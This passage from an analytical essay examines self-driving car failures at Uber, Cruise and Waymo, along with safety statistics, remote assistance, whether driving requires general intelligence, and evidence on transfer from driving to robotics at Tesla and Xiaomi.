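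The wrong classifications were errors of perception, and the wrong paths were errors of prediction. Both did so much damage because the software did not represent the simple fact that an object stays the same object when its label changes. A person who couldn't make out what was crossing the road would still have expected it to keep going. Uber later fixed the fault by making the software keep an object's history when its label changed, without adding any knowledge about people.

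### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over, according to a law firm's investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with California regulators. She survived with injuries.

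The engineering firm Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, and traced the dragging to three later errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. In a recall notice that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The car therefore pulled over, which would have been reasonable after a minor side collision because it clears the lane.

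But the false description did not account for a pedestrian. The car's sensors had detected the Nissan hitting her, Fox Business adds, and a moment later the car hit something itself. A driver who knew both facts and could no longer see her would suspect that she was under the car, even if he was wrong about which side the impact came from. As with the child who steps back behind the van, the Cruise car needed to keep track of a person its sensors were no longer tracking, and to put that ahead of clearing the lane.

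### Waymo and school buses, 2025–2026

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down its other side. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites 19 illegal passes documented by the Austin school district. In one, a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

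Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The company designs its cars to keep out of the way of buses. The cars had stopped or begun to stop, but the software then determined that they might be holding up the bus and moved them on. The cars already had this feature, but the fault appeared only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

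The software wrongly predicted that the bus was trying to leave. Perception was not the problem, since the cars had responded to the bus. The episode is also an accidental version of the experiment in which researchers alter a prediction and watch whether behaviour changes. Waymo's engineers changed the predictions, and the cars began to drive past school buses. This is fair evidence that Waymo's system forecasts what other road users will do and acts on those forecasts. But someone who knows why a bus puts out its stop arm would not think that the bus was waiting for the road to clear.

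Waymo changed the software that November so that keeping out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. On 12 January 2026 another of its cars stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a staff member in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The staff member misread the scene and answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

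Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

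### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions, some in the way of other traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it should go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and the cars waited.

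The cars had detected that the lights were out, and Waymo's account mentions no difficulty in predicting traffic. But they seem not to have connected one dark light with the next. A person who has driven through three dark junctions and past unlit shops concludes that the power is off and doesn't wonder about the fourth. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which suggests that they had been treating each junction largely as a separate case. People at the company made a separate mistake by failing to plan for a day when a whole fleet would face the same uncertainty.

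### Why one failure proves little

People made serious errors in all these cases. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact. Nobody would infer from this that the operator didn't know what pedestrians are. The Nissan driver in San Francisco fled. In Austin, five human drivers passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo car, four while the Waymo car was stopped and one just after it drove on.

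A failure shows that a driver did not use some piece of knowledge at a certain moment. The driver may have lacked that knowledge, or may have had it without acting on it. The second explanation is often right for people, who get tired and look away, but it is less likely for software. A fault in one software release can also cause the same mistake in 3,000 cars, whereas one person passing a stopped school bus is weak evidence about how other people drive. A pattern of similar failures is therefore better evidence of a gap in a system's knowledge than a single crash is, though only of that particular gap.

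A self-driving system may drive well and still have a collision. In January 2026, a real case similar to the example of the child behind the parked van happened outside a school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 miles per hour, below the limit of 25. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She reported minor injuries.

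Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before the contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. Waymo got the second figure from a model of a very good, undistracted driver, which it uses to judge individual events. Dolgov acknowledged in George and Dolgov that such a driver may not exist. If Waymo is right, the car reacted better than a person would have, but a person might have driven more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The car's speed of 17 miles per hour could reflect a prediction about hidden children, or just the speed it had reached after turning from a stop sign.

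### The record of safe driving

Waymo's successes far outnumber its failures. Its cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in 2026. By January 2026 it carried passengers in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Miami, Austin and Atlanta, and planned to add Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to Education Week (2026).

In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used data from 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities up to January 2025. They based the human crash rate on police-reported crashes in the same areas and adjusted it to match the streets where Waymo's cars do most of their driving. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

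Waymo employs the researchers, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check Waymo's side of the comparison. The insurer Swiss Re provided a different check in a joint study with Waymo, which found two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Human drivers would have produced about 26.

A self-driving car can be safer than the average human driver without understanding more than people do. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of US road deaths to human error, such as driving while impaired, distracted or fatigued. Software avoids those errors because it doesn't get drunk, distracted or tired.

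Driving in new cities tests a system's knowledge better than driving more miles in old ones, because the surroundings change. Waymo's expansion is evidence in its favour, but its move to faster roads exposed new gaps. In 2026 it recalled its software because cars on such roads might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA also reported a recall that year because cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

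Tesla's public record consists mostly of mileage. In July 2026, the company claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026). On the same day, Elluswamy said that every reported case involved another vehicle affecting a stationary robotaxi (Sina Finance, *Tesla Q2 earnings call transcript*, 2026). He also said that Tesla was spreading small numbers of cars over many cities to prove that the software works widely with little local effort.

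Six weeks later the total was 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). On 2 December Tesla announced more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that Tesla did not say whether this includes supervised driving. If the unsupervised total had kept growing as fast as in the summer, it would have reached between 7 and 8 million by then, so the 10 million may or may not include supervised miles.

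### What mileage can show

Suppose that all 10 million of Tesla's miles were driverless and that nobody died. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn).

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is therefore below 3 deaths per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million. NHTSA estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for all US driving in 2024, and the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2010. A fleet with 20 times the national death rate could still drive this distance without a death.

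| Miles without a death | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance that average human drivers would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 300 | 99% |
| 10 million | 30 | 89% |
| 100 million | 3 | 30% |
| 250 million | 1.2 | 5% |

Injury crashes are more common, so comparing them takes fewer miles. An earlier Waymo study put the human rate at about 2.8 per million miles. At that rate, people would have about one injury crash in 380,000 miles, with roughly a one in three chance of having none. Over 10 million miles, they would have about 28. A full count of Tesla's injury crashes over that distance, with the driverless miles listed separately, could show whether its cars do much better or worse than people.

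The calculation assumes that the driving software stays the same. In July 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were running an early form of FSD version 15 that lacked most of the planned improvements, so miles driven before and after those improvements come from somewhat different software. An update can also make the driving worse. Waymo's cars had already driven 100 million miles when the August 2025 release caused them to drive past school buses.

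### Help from a distance

Mileage figures also reflect the work of people outside the car. In Santa Monica, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. According to Sözcü (2026), Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that remote operators currently take control when a Cybercab gets stuck, and that Tesla is working on software to let the cars free themselves. MarketBeat (2026) reports that Tesla is holding back Cybercab sales partly because owners will need tools to recover a stuck car.

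Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, so they can't be doing most of the driving. But a little help may matter a great deal if it comes at the hardest moments. If a car asked for help once every 1,000 miles, and would have crashed without it in one case out of 100, assistants would answer 10,000 requests and prevent 100 crashes over 10 million miles. The crash record would be the same as if the car had handled those situations alone.

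Judging the software alone would require knowing how often it requests help, what it requests help with and what it would have done without an answer. Requesting help can itself be a sign of competence. The car in Austin had stopped and asked the right question, but it could not answer that question itself, as any child waiting for the bus could have.

Crash statistics also leave out failures that don't cause a collision. The Waymo cars that sat at dark junctions in San Francisco hit nobody, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault it recalled. A system that stops whenever it is unsure can have an excellent safety record and still depend on someone else to work out what is happening.

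Waymo's results are good evidence that its cars, supported by remote staff, have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same streets. The results don't show how much the software relies on forecasts and how much on good reactions suited to the places where it operates. If it relies mostly on reactions, then driving safely in those cities takes less understanding than Musk supposed, though driving everywhere might take more.

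## Would a car that can drive anywhere have to be generally intelligent?

Some people call driving an "AGI-complete" problem, meaning that solving it requires solving general intelligence. If they are right, a Level 5 car would have to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and calling an unfinished self-driving system a baby AGI would be easier to defend.

The term "AGI-complete" imitates "NP-complete" from computer science. Programmers can quickly convert any problem in a large class called NP into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for the whole class. Nobody has found a similar way to convert other tasks into driving. An engineer can't, for example, turn drafting a contract into a driving problem whose solution would provide the contract. Calling driving AGI-complete is therefore an informal judgement of how hard it is,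 and researchers have got such judgements wrong before. They once said much the same about machine translation, but programs that could do nothing else later translated well enough for everyday use.

### The argument from rare situations

In 2021 Musk came close to saying that driving is AGI-complete. He tweeted that unsupervised driving everywhere would require solving "a major part of real-world AI", according to Fox Business' *Tesla's Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, because people had designed the road system for "biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes. That July he admitted that he hadn't expected the problem to be so hard, adding that "nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality", as NDTV reported.

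Even so, a major part is not the whole, and "real-world AI" seems to leave out tasks such as proving theorems. His point about roads also shows at most that eyes and a brain are enough to drive on roads designed for people. Something else may be enough too, just as a stairlift can climb stairs designed for legs.

CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Transformation From Automaker To A Leader In Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes examples Musk gave on a call with investors. Cars encounter trucks that carry other trucks, he said, and one had encountered a kayak on a car roof with a small weight dangling from it, which the software had to ignore. Nobody could list every such oddity, but a problem with endless cases can still be simple. A pocket calculator correctly adds numbers that its designers never tried, because a few rules cover them all. The argument for AGI-completeness holds only if driving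 includes situations that no manageable set of rules covers.

The driving situations most likely to require general intelligence are those that depend on what people mean. Suppose a man in an orange vest stands beside a single traffic cone and waves the car onto the wrong side of the road. He may be a road worker, a neighbour helping after a water main burst, or a thief. A human driver might work out which from water running along the gutter or a digger parked round the corner. If the man holds up a piece of cardboard with "BRIDGE GONE" written on it, the driver has to read it, decide whether to believe it and work out which of her other routes use the same bridge. Interpreting these clues takes knowledge from outside driving, and nobody can say in advance what knowledge the next scene will require.

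*Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (kraemahz, 2022), a post on the online forum LessWrong, adds the problem of people who want the car to fail. They might box it in, throw paint at its cameras, stand in its path to delay it or pose as road workers to steal its cargo. The post also lists sinkholes and landslide debris, but hostile people make the stronger case for needing general intelligence because they can study the car. One commenter suggested that thieves could stop a self-driving car with cardboard figures, or with a group of people whom a human driver would recognise as attackers. If engineers taught the car to ignore cardboard, the thieves could switch to shop dummies.

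### How a car can manage with less

Another commenter replied that a car only has to make the kinds of decisions that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence could do. The car also has few actions to choose from. Whoever the man in the vest is, the car can follow his directions, creep forward, wait or turn around. It should respond the same way to a landslide, a sinkhole or a fallen piano, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

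The small number of actions doesn't show that a car could drive anywhere without general intelligence, since a jury chooses between only two verdicts and may need weeks of evidence to do it. The time limit is a better argument, because a driver with two seconds to react can't work through a long chain of reasoning, although she can still use something she learned twenty years ago.

People also handle many of these situations badly. A third commenter asked what a human driver would do if somebody stood in front of the car just to delay it. Level 5 requires only what a typically skilled driver could do, so a car can qualify even if it falls for tricks that also fool people. The commenter suggested that engineers design cars around the rules people actually follow, which differ from the written ones. In Karachi, according to the same discussion, drivers waiting at a red light on a quiet road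 pull away if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. An engineer who knows this custom can program it in. But then the engineer understands the custom and the car doesn't, so the car won't be able to follow the customs of a city she hasn't been told about. As for thieves who adapt, banks protect cash machines with locks, cameras and police, so the machines don't have to understand crime.

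A car that can't handle a situation can often stop safely and request help. But stopping on a railway crossing is dangerous, and the Waymo cars that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco got in the way of other traffic. A car that regularly stops where an ordinary driver would carry on also falls short of Level 5 by definition.

Engineers can replace some understanding with measurement. Lidar detects something solid 12 metres ahead whether or not the software can tell what it is, and a detailed map records where the lanes are even if the paint has worn away. Musk rejected part of this approach on the 2021 call, when he described radar as one of the last "crutches" and said vision was enough. If a car with only cameras needs more understanding than one with lidar, some of that need comes from Tesla's choice of sensors. Neither sensor solves the problem of the man in the vest, however,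 because knowing how far away he is doesn't show what he intends to do.

A company can also choose where its cars drive, and Level 4 services combine this with all the other substitutes. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid weekly rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) promotes the cars as a way to reach the beach, a hockey game or the airport, and these trips don't require general intelligence. Such services show that a company can offer a lot of useful driving without first settling whether driving anywhere is AGI-complete. They can't refute that claim, because they drive only where the company chooses to operate.

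### Brooks's argument from slow progress

In May 2019 Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, used driving to argue that general intelligence was a long way off. An AGI with human abilities ought to be able to drive, he reasoned, because people can. Driving is therefore a lower bound on AGI, and he thought it a very low one. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project before running the company Aurora, expected driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". If driving takes that long, AGI must take at least as long:

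time until AGI ≥ time until a car can drive anywhere.

Brooks contrasted this with a survey at a 2018 conference, in which 37 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI within 5 to 10 years.

Even if a general intelligence could drive anywhere, it does not follow that a car that can drive anywhere must be generally intelligent. A general intelligence should also be able to play chess well, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess. Brooks wrote that a self-driving car does not need human-level general intelligence. When a reader suggested that full autonomy would take an almost complete AGI, he replied that he was not so sure, but might be too optimistic.

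Success in driving would still be some evidence. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 10 per cent chance and Level 5 by then a 50 per cent chance, and believes that AGI would bring Level 5 with it. If Level 5 arrives in time, her estimate for AGI should rise to

P(AGI | Level 5) = P(AGI) / P(Level 5) = 0.10 / 0.50 = 20%.

If Level 5 does not arrive, her estimate falls to zero. If she had been 90 per cent sure of Level 5 beforehand, its arrival would have raised her estimate only to about 11 per cent. The increase comes from ruling out the futures in which machines can't drive. It is not evidence that work on driving helps anyone build AGI, which Musk's argument requires.

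Brooks's inequality is sound if AGI includes driving, but the date he used in it is less certain. A reader pointed out that Urmson had elsewhere predicted small deployments within five years, then a phase-in of 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that the early services would not be Level 5, because they would run in limited areas where a confused car could stop. He was right about that, but how fast driverless cars spread also depends on many things besides how well they drive.

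Waymo's expansion in 2026 shows some of them. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company let riders in gradually in Denver, San Diego and Tampa after tens of thousands had signed up. *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) says that in November the company added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to its Los Angeles service area. The cars still couldn't serve the city's international airport, which had said it would admit them once its long-delayed passenger train opened, and human-level intelligence in the cars would not have removed that condition.

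By then Waymo operated in 15 US cities. Over the same year, general models advanced quickly in mathematics and coding, and an AI system's feat in mathematics set off the exchange between Musk and LeCun. Anyone who had treated slow progress in driving as a sign of slow progress in AI would have been badly surprised. The inequality still holds, because a system that proves theorems and writes software but can't drive lacks one of the abilities Brooks included in AGI. But someone who defines AGI by the work people do at a computer can leave driving out, and then the inequality no longer applies.

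In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, offered a reason for the different speeds. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Developers can change software quickly, and serving another user costs them little. To serve more passengers at once, a robotaxi company has to build more cars.

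### The teenager who learns in 20 hours

LeCun's complaint that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours is about sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given number of examples. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* similarly compares a teenager, who needs less than 100 hours, with Waymo's cars, which had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow.

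How much more experience Waymo's system has had than a new teenage driver depends on what is counted. At an average of 20 miles per hour, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would take 10 million hours, or 500,000 times as long as 20 hours of lessons. But a 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has already had about 93,000 hours to learn how things move and what people want. If those hours count, the ratio falls to about 107. If 20 billion miles of simulated driving count too, it rises to about 11,000. All these ratios are uncertain because outsiders don't know how many of the miles Waymo used for training. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years.

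The LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap between people and deep learning disappears in a fair comparison, because teenagers start driving lessons with nearly two decades of training. The post presented the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes as someone who thinks the gap shows that current algorithms are far from what the brain does. Byrnes replied that he had never ignored the teenager's earlier life. He claimed that no known algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then practise in real cars for 30 hours and drive as well as a person. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

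The post's author agreed that a few ideas were missing but doubted that the method would be easy, partly because the network might be too big for a car's computer. The author gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of an existing learning algorithm could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, far more than any teenager spends in driving lessons but less than a fifth of the hours she has been awake in her life.

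Evolution may also have given children useful expectations about objects and people before they learn anything. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, too little to store a trained network. But a small amount of built-in knowledge may be enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites research in which programmers gave a system built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people do. Patel also argues that sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, since blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. This is a good point about intelligence in general but a weak one about driving, to which years of seeing are directly relevant.

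People probably need less experience to learn to drive than self-driving systems do, even counting the years before their first lesson, but nobody can say how much less. A car may not need to match them, because a company can make up for inefficient learning with enormous amounts of practice, and the finished car may drive just as well on the roads it has practised for. Efficient learning matters most when the situation is new and there is no time to practise. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this efficiency.

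### The march of nines

In about 2014, an early Waymo car drove Karpathy around Palo Alto without a mistake, and he thought the technology was very close. He now describes the years since as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine of reliability, 99 per cent is two nines and 99.9 per cent is three, and each extra nine takes the same amount of work. If c is the work needed for one nine and ε is the share of trips that still fail, then

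total work = c × log₁₀(1/ε).

The same work therefore prevents fewer and fewer failures. Over a million trips, the first nine prevents 900,000 failures and the fourth prevents 900.

Karpathy guessed that Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. At the human rate of about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, people complete 99.997 per cent of ten-mile trips without one, which is about four and a half nines. A team whose car fails on one trip in ten would need three and a half more nines to match that, which would take about seven years at that pace. The estimate is rough, because Karpathy wasn't sure of his count and most failed trips do not injure anyone.

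Whether the last nines require understanding depends partly on how quickly the remaining kinds of trouble become rarer. Suppose the most common kind causes a failure once every 1,000 miles, the second once every 4,000, and the rth once every 1,000 × r² miles. Fixing the ten most common kinds leaves about one failure every 10,000 miles. Fixing 100 leaves one every 100,000 miles, and fixing 1,000 leaves one every million. Each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, the engineers can't be fixing the kinds one at a time by hand. They may have automated the work, or one improvement may fix many kinds at once, as understanding why people wave at cars would.

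Musk's answer in 2021 was to collect more cases. He said the key was a massive data set, and that well over a million Teslas were recording rare situations. In the example, the 1,000th kind of trouble occurs once every billion miles. A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would meet it ten times a year, which might be enough to train on. They would meet the 10,000th kind only once in ten years. A large fleet can therefore use examples in place of understanding until the examples run out, and that may be enough to match human drivers. Matching the human rate of about one injury crash every 360,000 miles would take only about 360 fixes. Once the examples run out, a car has to respond sensibly to things it has never met. The frequencies here are invented, and if real ones fall more slowly, the examples will run out sooner.

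Remote staff can also provide some of a self-driving system's reliability. Karpathy suspects that they are more involved than passengers might expect, although he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. He thinks companies still use people but have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

Patel raised an objection with Karpathy that, if correct, would make the last nines easier to reach. He said much of the long effort on driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, and that models trained on text and images now have these abilities already. Engineers would not have to train such a model specially to handle somebody waving a car down the road. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of the problem these models solve without further work, because they still make many mistakes. If Patel is right, understanding does help with the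 last nines, but cars get it from models that learned it from text and images. Musk's argument depends on knowledge gained from driving transferring to everything else.

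## Does what is learned from driving carry over to other tasks?

Suppose engineers take a network that has learned to drive and train it to load a dishwasher with a robot arm. If driving taught it things about objects and motion that are useful beyond the road, it should need less training than an untrained network would. Researchers call this transfer, which means learning one task better or faster because of training on another. The third step of Musk's argument is a claim about transfer, so an experiment on transfer tests it more directly than even a long record of safe driving.

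### A fair test

A test of whether learning from driving carries over to controlling a robot arm needs three networks of the same size and design. The experimenter trains the first on driving recordings and the second on the same number of hours of general video, such as people cooking, playing sport and repairing bicycles. The third gets no training at this stage, so its weights are still random. She gives each network a new output layer, because steering and acceleration commands can't control an arm, and trains all three on the same demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm. She then counts how often the arm puts a cup in a rack without dropping it under each network's control.

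If S(n) is the success rate after n demonstrations, she has two differences to look at:

S_driving(n) − S_scratch(n)

S_driving(n) − S_video(n)

She can tell from the first whether learning to drive helped at all, and from the second whether it helped more than other video would have. The figures below are invented.

| Demonstrations | From scratch | Driving first | General video first |
|---|---|---|---|
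| 50 | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 52% |
| 200 | 35% | 52% | 63% |
| 500 | 52% | 66% | 74% |

In this invented case, the network that learned to drive first needs 200 demonstrations to reach 52 per cent, and the one that starts from scratch needs 500. Some of what the first network learned from driving helps it control an arm, so the third step holds in a weak sense. But the network that began with general video needs only 100, so driving would be worse preparation than a random selection of other things people film.

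Driving recordings could still supply something that general video lacks. To test this, the experimenter would train two more networks on general video, then give one an extra thousand hours of driving and the other an extra thousand hours of general video. If the network given driving recordings learned the dishwasher task faster, they would be worth adding to general video, even though they are a poor substitute for it.

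She also needs enough attempts to rule out chance. If each robot makes 50 attempts after 200 demonstrations, the 11-point gap between driving and general video is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Making the gap twice its standard error takes about 160 attempts per robot.

The driving network might even do worse than the one that starts from scratch, an effect researchers call negative transfer. A network that has thoroughly learned to avoid whatever grows larger in its camera may have to unlearn that habit to control an arm, which has to move towards the cup until the cup fills the picture.

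### The case for transfer, and what Tesla has shown

A self-driving car and a household robot both have to use cameras to locate things, predict what will move and act in time. In *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction*, a survey of AI for the physical world, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put driving, navigation and robotics in one category and write the policy for all of them as π(aₜ | hₜ, l), where h is the record of what the machine has observed and done, l is an instruction and a is the next action. On this view, driving is one case of a general problem, and only the body differs. But the formula fits a robot vacuum cleaner just as well, and it doesn't show that a policy learned for one machine would help another.

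Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, has described driving as the first large application of embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world through a body, with other robots to follow. Cars already carry cameras and sell by the million, so they supply data on a scale that no other robot can. Wayve said in 2025 that a system trained mainly on British roads had adapted to American ones with about 500 hours of local driving. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that what is learned from driving carries over to other tasks.

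Tesla's Elluswamy went further in June 2026. According to Sina, he said that Tesla was building one foundation model for all robots, and that the same model that drives a car today would carry boxes in a factory tomorrow. He presented three products as versions of it: the cars, the humanoid robot Optimus, and Digital Optimus, an agent that operates a computer and cleared an email inbox in his demonstration. The amount of data Tesla's fleet collects lends the idea some support. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's shareholder meeting that December, says the cars add as much driving data every day as one person would produce in 500 years of continuous driving. That is more than 4 million hours, while robot researchers often work with a few dozen hours of data.

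"The same model" can mean several things, and only some of them involve what was learned from driving. A company might run its cars and robots on the same chip, train them in the same data centre, or use the same software to sort and label recordings. This makes a robot cheaper to develop, but it doesn't show that learning to drive helps a robot learn other tasks. Transfer in the sense of the third step requires the robot to start from weights (learned parameters) that came from driving, and to learn faster as a result.

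| What the car and the robot might share | Would it show transfer from driving? | What Tesla has made public |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | No | The AI4 chip runs both |
| Training computers | No | A 400-megawatt installation, due by the end of 2026, serves both |
| Network design | No, if engineers train it afresh | In 2022 the robot used the car's design for detecting occupied space |
| Simulator | Only if the robot's version starts from the car's weights | Generated video of Optimus in a factory |
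| Driving-trained weights | Yes, if the robot learns faster with them | A general claim of one model, without a measurement |

Tesla has said the most about the shared designs. At its AI Day in September 2022, an engineer explained that Optimus ran the same occupancy network as the cars, and that the only change was the training data, which the team had to collect again. The engineer was describing a design that works in both cars and robots. If what the network learned from driving had carried over by itself, the team would have needed little new data. In October 2025 Elluswamy said that Tesla's learned simulator also worked for Optimus, and showed simulator-generated video of the robot moving through a factory. He didn't report how much robot data the simulator needed, or how it compared with one that hadn't been trained on driving.

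凤凰网科技 reports that, under the plan Tesla gave shareholders in December 2026, an "Optimus Academy" will give the Optimus robots their basic training on data from people, then have them practise in simulation and in the real world. The engineers may load weights from the car first, but Tesla hasn't said so. Even a very capable Optimus would be weak evidence of transfer from driving, because its skill might come from the human data.

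### Xiaomi's combined training

Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, has published much more than Tesla about training models on driving and robotics together. Its team describes *MiMo-Embodied* (2025) as the first open model to combine the two fields, and reports that the fields "exhibit strong positive transfer and mutually reinforce one another".

The model has 7 billion parameters and answers questions about images and video. The team tested it on 17 robotics benchmarks and 12 driving benchmarks. The robotics benchmarks fall into three groups. In the first, the model marks the point in a picture where a robot should grasp an object, such as the handle of a pink spoon, or put it down. The second covers distances, directions and layouts, and the third covers what a robot should do next. The team started from MiMo-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained copies of it further in different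 ways.

| Further training | Grasping and placing | Spatial questions | Planning robot tasks | All robot benchmarks | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Driving only | 26.3 | 56.3 | 39.3 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Robot tasks only | 58.9 | 61.0 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 32.3 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.6 | 62.0 | 50.5 | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in stages | 65.6 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 63.7 | 63.4 |

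The second row comes closest to Musk's third step, and its results count against his claim. After training on driving alone, the model did worse on the robot benchmarks than before, and its score for grasping and placing fell by almost a third. Its score on spatial questions, where a driver's knowledge of distance and layout ought to help most, rose by one point.

The loss of robot skills after driving training could be forgetting rather than interference specific to driving. Networks often lose old skills when developers train them on a narrow new subject, and a copy of MiMo-VL trained only on X-rays might have lost as much. Xiaomi didn't run that comparison. Training the model only on robot tasks did much less damage, lowering its driving score by 0.4 points. Xiaomi writes that this version performed strongly in both fields, but the robot training didn't improve its driving.

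The best evidence for transfer is the mixed run, which combined driving and robot examples. The team kept the total amount of training about the same, so driving examples presumably replaced some robot examples, yet the robot score rose from 57.4 to 59.2. The driving score fell by 2.2 points. More than half of the robot gain came from the three planning benchmarks. Perhaps predicting what a cyclist will do is good practice for predicting the next step in a kitchen. Or perhaps any varied questions about video would have helped as much, which an experimenter could test by replacing the driving examples with general video. Xiaomi reports one score for each version, with no range of error, so the 1.8-point gain might not appear in a second run.

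Training in stages produced the highest scores in both fields, and the team credits the staging with reducing interference between them. But the staged training also includes written reasoning practice and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, and these may account for much of the improvement. It also teaches robot tasks first and driving afterwards, so the results don't show whether learning to drive first helps with other tasks. All the scores in the table are for answers to questions. The team showed the model marking targets for a robot in several household scenes, but did not report how often a robot then succeeded.

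A year later, *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from Xiaomi's car division, described a learned simulator for cars and robots. The paper reports that engineers trained one shared network on 12.6 million clips, of which 5.4 million show driving, 3.6 million show robots or people's hands at work, and 3.6 million are general video. They split the network into separate versions only in the last stage, with one producing seven camera views for a car and another producing three for a robot.

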